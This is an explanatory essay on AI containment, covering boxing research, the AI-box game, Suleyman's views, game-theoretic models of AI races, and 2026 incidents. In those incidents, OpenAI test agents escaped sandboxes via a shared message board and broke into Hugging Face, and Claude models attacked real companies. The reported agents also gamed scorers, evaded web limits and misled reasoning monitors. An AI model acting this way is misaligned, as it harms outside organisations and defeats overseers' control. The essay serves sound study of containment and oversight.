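# Institutional incentives for keeping AI contained

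## What does it mean to contain an AI, and what does a technical box leave to people?

AI containment means keeping an AI system's weights, its use and its access to the outside world within limits that its developer or a state has set. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A system that cannot reach the internet does fewer jobs for customers, and its developer learns less about how it behaves in ordinary use. The people who can loosen these limits are often the people who would gain by doing so, such as an engineer whose experiment would run faster with a network connection, a manager with a launch date or an investor waiting for revenue. Whether a dangerous system stays contained therefore depends partly on computer security and partly on what these people and their organisations stand to gain or lose.

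Boxing is the technical part of containment: it isolates a system with hardware, software and network barriers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. That made sense for computer scientists thinking about an experimental system in a laboratory, but it makes less sense for a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability and sells access to them.

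### Access, weights and use

When engineers configure a system, they usually set limits on what it can reach while running, such as files, passwords, the internet, and tools for sending email or spending money. Their managers decide how much inconvenience to accept on the project for the sake of security.

The weights need guarding because they are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but only a few are needed to run the finished model. If the owner of a dangerous model deletes it, they may have no way to prove to outsiders that every copy is gone. Executives decide how much to spend on protecting the weights, investors decide whether to fund it, and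 governments can require a minimum.

Use covers who may run the model and for what purpose. It includes internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company, whether or not it also releases the model publicly. Senior managers normally make these decisions, under pressure from investors, and a government can forbid or delay a release by law. A company can easily shut down a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

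### The price of a strong box

Developers test a new AI system to find out what it can do, but testing a capable enough system may be dangerous because the system could falsify the results, copy itself to other computers or talk its operators into something unwise. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) therefore proposed software containers, or boxes, in which researchers could study an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that performs at a human level on most mental tasks) without having to trust it.

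Babcock and colleagues sorted possible containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably reduces performance or ease of development, and heavy containment severely hinders the work. One heavy measure would let the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions, which would leave it little room to manipulate anyone but also make it much less useful. Babcock and colleagues thought the strong measures available in 2016 were too burdensome for competitive projects, and expected researchers at the time to adopt light ones at most.

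Babcock and colleagues also warned that if a box is secure but awkward to use, a researcher will at some point break something critical to get around a limitation. Even an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks, can fail because developers connect the computer to a network to work around a technical problem. They offer no data for these predictions about staff, though anyone who has worked under strict office IT rules will find them easy to believe.

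The container in this scheme provides a mechanism, but developers still have to set the policy: who may talk to the system, through what channel, and how much caution its apparent intelligence calls for. Babcock and colleagues describe containment as a tool for testing and developing systems with better safety properties, and say it is not a long-term solution. Someone therefore eventually has to declare the testing finished. That decision usually falls to the organisation that paid for the training, and each further week of tests delays its income.

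### The gatekeeper

The suspicion that people are the weak part of the box goes back to at least 2002, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published an account of an argument he kept having. Someone would propose sealing an AI in hardware with a single text channel to its programmers. Yudkowsky would answer that an intelligence well above the human level would persuade a person to let it out, and the other person would say that no words could do that. Yudkowsky offered to settle the argument with a game in which he played the AI, the sceptic played the gatekeeper, and the two talked online for at least two hours. If the AI was still in the box at the end, the gatekeeper collected a small sum.

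Nathan Russell played the AI-box game in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let the AI out. *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) reports three later games for thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky won the first and lost the other two. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded people to let the AI out, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The first two games do show that a person can feel certain they will refuse and still let the AI out.

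For anyone interested in organisations, what the rules exclude matters more than the score. The human playing the AI could not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world. The gatekeeper alone could open the box, was free to do so, and could not consult friends or a committee; Yudkowsky listed committees only as a variant for others to try. A real developer differs in two ways, which have opposite effects. Approval from several people ought to be harder to win than approval from one. But the gatekeepers in the games lost money by opening the box, whereas a company that opens one usually has a product to sell, so its keepers may not need any persuading from the AI. Both of Yudkowsky's defeats came when the gatekeeper had thousands of dollars to lose, but three games are far too few to show that a large enough penalty keeps a box shut. The players also differed, since by his account the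 later ones were merely curious where the earlier ones had been convinced.

Other early work focused more on restricting what the system does than on where it runs. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied the oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous. The owner of an oracle is also under steady temptation to let it act directly, because its advice has no effect until a person reads it and acts. In high-frequency trading, where programs make decisions within fractions of a second, the opportunity is gone by then, and the owner can remove the delay by letting the system trade for itself. An owner who resists has still contained only one system, and the next organisation to build an oracle faces the same temptation,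 perhaps with smaller financial reserves.

### Suleyman's wider sense of containment

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, uses the word "containment" most broadly. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar use it to mean the ability to monitor, restrict, control and, if necessary, shut down a technology. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an essay taken from the book, Suleyman describes guardrails at many levels, an "interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms", and warns against imagining a "magic box" that seals a technology away. A laboratory's box would be one of these mechanisms, alongside licensing, audits and treaties.

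The history of attempts to contain technology is not encouraging. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a summary of Suleyman's book, names the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle (a device that sped up weaving) as technologies that people tried to hold back. It also cites the general resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and in China under the Qianlong emperor. None of these efforts worked in the long run. A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, complains that Suleyman undermines his own appeal by telling such stories, including that of the Ottoman Empire's failed restrictions on printing.

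Suleyman concedes most of this. In *It's imperative*, Jamali (2023) suggested that Suleyman was arguing for containment while also showing it to be more or less impossible, and Suleyman agreed. He argues that technologies get cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. He considers nuclear weapons a partial exception but a poor guide to AI, because they are expensive and complicated and need dangerous radioactive material, while AI software is increasingly cheap and within reach of millions of people. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he offers aircraft as a success, thanks to an extremely strict licensing regime. But licensing made flying safe while aircraft spread across the world, so the example works only if containment means safe use. It doesn't show whether a dangerous model can be kept in few hands.

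His better answer is that some technologies are easier to contain than others. The essay's criteria include whether a technology has one purpose or many, whether it is made of material or software, and how fast its price is falling. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Chemical weapons bring limited advantages, so a state loses little by giving them up. AI is hard to contain by nearly all of these criteria, since it is general-purpose software and those who lead in it can expect large economic and military gains. Physical constraints make containment easier, because advanced chips require specialised and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge. Barnett likewise notes that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end AI chips.

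Suleyman also argues that regulation alone will fall short, because it offers no alternative to the financial rewards and does nothing about strategic necessity. He calls for "a completely new set of incentives for all parties", but is less clear about what these would be. His book closes with ten steps, including a huge safety research programme, independent audits, export controls to buy time, and international agreements. In *AI's Wave*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) find many of the proposals naive. Suleyman wants an Apollo programme for AI safety, but they reply that international AI safety is more like raising people out of poverty, a far less tractable problem than putting a man on the moon. They also doubt that any nation or multilateral body could detect and prevent dangerous development elsewhere.

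The criticism is fair. The claim in one of the book's chapter titles that containment "must be possible" expresses a need and gives no reason to expect success. Still, the historical cases mostly show that permanent containment fails. A developer that wants to finish its tests, or a government that wants safety research to catch up, is asking only for a delay, and long-run failures are much weaker evidence that a delay can't work.

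### Barriers, incentives and some economics

A barrier restricts the system, for example by blocking a connection or stopping a program, while an incentive changes what the people containing it gain or lose by leaving the barrier in place. A developer with excellent barriers and strong reasons to remove them will probably remove some. Economists would call this loosening containment for a return, whether the developer skips checks, widens access or releases the system early. A developer with every reason to contain a system will also fail if it lacks a strong enough barrier, and a bigger fine will not help unless there is time to build one.

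The central economic idea here is the externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others and that the party doesn't count when deciding. In an invented example, a developer can earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, before its safety tests are complete. The early release adds one percentage point to the chance of a $20 billion accident, an expected cost of $200 million. If the developer would bear only a quarter of the damage, it weighs an expected loss of $50 million against a gain of $100 million and releases the model early. The other $150 million of expected harm falls on people who had no say. Real developers know neither the probability nor the cost, which makes it easier to settle on a convenient guess.

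A developer can have private reasons to withhold its model's weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of when developers should publish their weights, points out that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and a company's hold over its platform, whether or not it improves anyone's security. Publishing the weights can also benefit a company commercially, by winning users or making a competitor's product worthless, while third parties bear the harm from misuse. A company that sells access through its own servers therefore has a commercial reason both to guard its weights closely and to give the running system as many customers and tools as it can. Its guarding of the weights does not show that the rest of its containment is sound.

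Competition adds a second difficulty. Suppose the $100 million consists of sales taken from a rival, and the rival has the same choice. If both wait, neither gains anything. If one releases early and the other waits, the first comes out $50 million ahead after its share of the expected damage, and the second loses $100 million. If both release early, neither takes sales from the other, and each is left with $50 million of expected damage from its own model. Each developer does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release and end up worse off than if both had waited. This is a collective-action problem, because both would prefer joint restraint but neither has a reason to hold back alone. The outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own conduct, so it can last even though it is bad for both.

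In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) sees the industry in roughly this position, where less safe models might develop faster and operate more freely. When he wrote this, he led a Microsoft team trying to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance), so the pressure he describes applies to his own company too.

In the example, goodwill from one developer would not solve the problem, but changing the payoffs would. If each developer had to pay for the full $200 million of expected harm from its own early release, each would do better to wait, whatever the other did. No court could impose that liability on states. Barnett argues that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint requires a way for each side to verify that the others are also holding back.

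## What did the containment failures of 2026 show about the organisations involved?

In July 2026 two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Their staff were running cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems, to decide what safeguards it would need before release. Unlike the developers in the invented example, neither company had released a model early to take sales from a rival. Staff had switched off some of the protections in customers' versions to see the models' full abilities, so containment during the tests depended heavily on the isolated test environment and whoever was monitoring it.

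### From the first sighting to disclosure

OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, consists of 898 hacking tasks. The company ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released, and on a research model it never intended to release. Each agent (a copy of a model working on a task with software tools) was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no contact with other agents. The agents got around both limits by exploiting flaws in a shared software service.

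According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, staff saw signs of a containment failure in late May, while the company was training research models. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed prohibited internet access. On June 27, a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

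Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known holes closed. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, although colleagues had seen it in May and again in June. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

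Agents reached the internet again the next day. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

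Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, an alert about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation. Staff connected the two events on July 20, and the company disclosed this publicly on July 21. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, and judges its monitoring inadequate.

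OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the tests before the intrusion, but no one person seems to have had all the relevant facts. The company writes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, says that they should have, and it is hard to disagree.

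The account of who knew what, and when, rests on OpenAI's word, and outsiders can check little of it. The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response process. METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing credits, and it admits it worried that its handling of the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

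### An open connection that nobody checked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that staff began on July 23, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next day. They reviewed 141,006 runs. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

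The tests came from Irregular, an outside company that builds evaluations. Each asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional organisation's machines, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company had properly checked the connection before the tests, and there was no real-time monitoring, which might have exposed the mistake. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had defeated a barrier, Claude used a connection that people had left open.

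The failures still affected real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

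A fourth case surfaced in August. While collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate, Anthropic's staff found a batch that their first search had missed. It included a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. The size of the search is reassuring, but it also suggests how much the company had been leaving unread. Before July, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over.

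Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. For its September assessment, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The first account was more convenient for a company that sells the model, but Anthropic attributes the error to its wish to disclose quickly, and it published the correction itself.

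### Beyond the two disclosures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident, though nothing was misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

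Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

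In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) showed that the problems extended beyond hacking exercises. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and the company briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic rates the real-world impact of these cases as minimal and considers them much less serious than the break-ins.

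### Faults, behaviour and choices

Some of the causes were technical. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the shared service that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about, and someone had misconfigured the machines in Anthropic's tests. Better technical containment would have helped in both cases, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

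The models' behaviour also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Anthropic later simulated its own incidents, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute rates, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap between the models suggests that training can make them easier to contain.

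OpenAI chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards. It had a decent reason, since a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company supervised the tests less than its products, even though the tests needed more supervision without that protection.

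OpenAI already had a suitable tool in its chain-of-thought monitors, which scan the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but did not run on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what its investigation found to improve the monitors before testing them. Anthropic's results suggest that a model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. With that reasoning hidden from the monitor, the figure rose to about 50%.

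The main problem at OpenAI was poor escalation, as people saw the warning signs but didn't pass them on. At Anthropic, the weak point was the division of work with a contractor. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which in these cases the contractor had built. When two companies share a task like this, each can easily assume that the other has checked the connection.

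### Were incentives to blame?

The companies' own accounts partly support the claim that commercial pressure loosens containment. OpenAI writes that its network controls "balanced security and utility", because some work needed web browsing or software downloads. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to make this trade-off between safety and convenience. Anthropic is more open about its pace. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. The company suspects that flaws in these environments contributed to the models' conduct in the incidents.

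Neither company describes a manager who refused a check because it cost too much, or a launch date that forced a test to go ahead. OpenAI restarted evaluations two days after discovering an administrator-level break-in, which looks hurried, but it gives no reason for the timing, and the responders may have thought they had fixed the problem. The advice on June 27 to let the run continue is also unexplained. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien written before the technical report came out, mentions media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to incidents of this kind. If managers set such warnings aside to save time, that would be much stronger evidence, but the memo does not cover who gave the warnings or how the company responded.

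The British case is also evidence against a purely commercial explanation. AISI has no model to sell and no competitors, yet it chose to leave the internet connection on, apparently because testers want realistic results. Saving money is also an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's lapse, since checking whether a test machine is online costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. It is more likely that nobody was clearly responsible for checking.

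Incentives could still explain why nobody had it. Companies had built elaborate safeguards for the products their customers use but gave less attention to evaluations, which bring in no revenue. The harm also fell largely on strangers, as one would expect with an externality. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asks OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law, so the public was relying on voluntary disclosure. All of this fits the economic explanation, but that explanation is an inference. It is clearer that both companies let their models' abilities grow faster than their means of supervising them.

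### What the companies changed, and the price

OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and by July 25 had stopped all training and use of it. High-risk work no longer has direct internet access, and chain-of-thought monitoring is now compulsory for all training and evaluations in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools. The most relevant change is that responders to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, whereas previously a worried employee had to make the case for stopping. The company is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

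OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments, some of which were still out of use at the end of August. It built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who work with pre-release models under reduced safeguards must now commit to keeping tests offline by default, verifying this before each evaluation, telling the model what is out of bounds and monitoring it live. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial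 eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, which is much more than METR had at OpenAI. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

The largest sacrifices Anthropic has reported came before any of these disclosures. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and, during the freeze, flagged more than 10% of them for faults. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Such sacrifices by a company in a race are evidence against the idea that competition rules out restraint. But Anthropic overlooked evaluations in this work, especially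 those run by outside partners, so the January break-in stayed undiscovered and the connection stayed open.

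## Why does competition reward developers who loosen containment?

In an invented example, a frontier developer can earn $2 billion by loosening containment, perhaps by connecting a new model to the internet before staff have finished testing it. The connection adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $1,000 billion of harm, so the expected cost to society is $10 billion. The developer can lose no more than its $50 billion in assets, so its own expected cost is only $0.5 billion. It therefore loosens containment and expects a net gain of $1.5 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay in full for the harm it caused.

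If a rival has the same choice and loosens containment while the developer holds back, some of the developer's customers leave and it loses a further $3 billion. Loosening would then earn the developer $2 billion and save it $3 billion, a gain of $5 billion before accounting for the risk. The outcome depends on how much of the risk each developer must bear.

| Each developer's expected private cost | Best choice if the rival contains | Best choice if the rival loosens | Equilibrium |
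|---|---|---|---|
| Below $2bn | Loosen | Loosen | Both loosen |
| Between $2bn and $5bn | Contain | Loosen | Both contain, or both loosen |
| Above $5bn | Contain | Contain | Both contain |

Suppose each developer stood to lose $400 billion in an accident, so that its expected private cost was $4 billion. If both contain, neither gains nor loses. If both loosen, each earns $2 billion but takes on $4 billion of risk, leaving it $2 billion worse off. Each would contain if it were confident that its rival would too. But a developer that expects its rival to loosen will also loosen, because containing alone would cost it $3 billion. If the expected private cost were below $2 billion, reassurance about the rival would not help, because each developer would loosen whatever the other did.

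The example includes only the damage from a developer's own accident. A large enough accident at the rival could ruin both companies, and economists disagree about whether this risk makes either of them more careful.

Containment takes time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns directly that market competition or an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints. This is plausible, but most of the formal models study how fast developers work or how much effort they put into safety, and results about speed do not always carry over to containment.

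### A race for one prize

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

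The teams also differ from zero-sum competitors in that they may get some benefit from a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity", e, for how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, which is worth more when enmity is high, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

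With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the formula gives two teams a safety level of one half, and so a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because ability then matters more than corner-cutting and a team gains less by skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

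Less obviously, information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front, while a leader with a comfortable margin can be careful. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell which of these situations they are in.

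The effects of information and of the number of teams both have exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, full information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

If the safety level stands for the strictness of containment, the model describes a developer that gives up tests and isolation to finish sooner. The model is bleak partly because the teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other or make agreements. Enmity between teams is the easiest part to change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to show that a pledge to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits would have the same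 effect as lowering enmity.

### How many rivals make a race dangerous?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the number of firms matters, though for a different reason. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

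Dziuda argues in UChicago Harris (2026) that joining the race can be rational for a firm. A catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The same reasoning helps explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. It also complicates proposals to restrict computing power. In a market with few competitors, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because it leaves more for safety.

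Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a different conclusion about the effect of adding competitors. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. They all end up choosing the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level is an equilibrium. The effect of a third or fourth competitor depends on the model, but two are enough for a dangerous race in both Polborn's model and that of Armstrong and colleagues, so mergers may not solve the problem if at least two competitors remain.

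### When can rivals slow down together?

Real companies watch one another for years and can change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September Amodei publicly called for pacing, or slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

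Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses its development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' maximum. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard never falls, and usually grows, as that firm gets further above the threshold.

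A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Racing instead of pacing adds 1−g to their speed, so it raises the growth of their profits by (1−g)(α−β). Fudenberg and Koh compare this with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual risk. Joint pacing pays each firm at least as much as joint racing if

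effective hazard ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if its rival slowed down too. The rival keeps advancing and taking profits from the firm whether or not the firm slows down, so by slowing down the firm loses its own growth, worth (1−g)α. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds this higher loss.

The two figures divide the possibilities much as $2 billion and $5 billion do in the invented example. If the effective hazard is below the lower figure, racing is an equilibrium and firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing. If it is between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the firms can get stuck in the one they like less. If it is above the higher figure, pacing is still an equilibrium but perpetual racing is not.

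In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Racing and pacing are then both equilibria for effective hazards between 0.5 and 1, and the illustration uses 0.9. Per unit of initial profit, two firms that start level at the threshold each get 0.40 by pacing and about 0.34 by racing. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival never slows down, the leader gets 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once. That gain of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would do much better if both paced.

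Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, because firms then give up less growth by waiting for it. It is also easier when firms are more patient or the hazard is higher. Firms can keep an agreement going if each paces as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier.

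The leading firm's choice also depends on where it starts. If it is already far above the safety threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to danger in the meantime. This is worrying because the break-ins of 2026 suggest that the leading models are already too capable for their developers to supervise adequately.

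### Secrecy and trust

Frontier developers can also hide their progress by deploying a model only internally. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a delay, L, before a firm sees its rival's new capabilities. A firm that secretly breaks an agreement to pace can build a lead of L(1−g) before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, while joint racing is an equilibrium at any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by working inside companies and tracking their internal research.

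They probably understate the danger of secrecy, because they assume a hidden model creates no risk until the firm deploys it, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests.

This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually increases the danger, because the competitors can respond to it differently. In their model, a team learns how close its rival is and can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace and can punish it if it hasn't. For containment, this suggests that developers should let rivals check their conduct but need not reveal their technical secrets, though the two may be hard to separate in practice.

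*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot resume development once they stop. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust matters too, because racing to disaster is the only possible outcome when each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Faster detection can even make things worse for a time, because each firm is then tempted to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first.

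### Separating the prize from the shared risk

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI labs. The scenario begins with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win it. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

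The labs are pushed to hurry for two reasons. First, they compete for a prize, and a lab gains at its rivals' expense. Second, there is a hazard externality. With three labs, each takes account of only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

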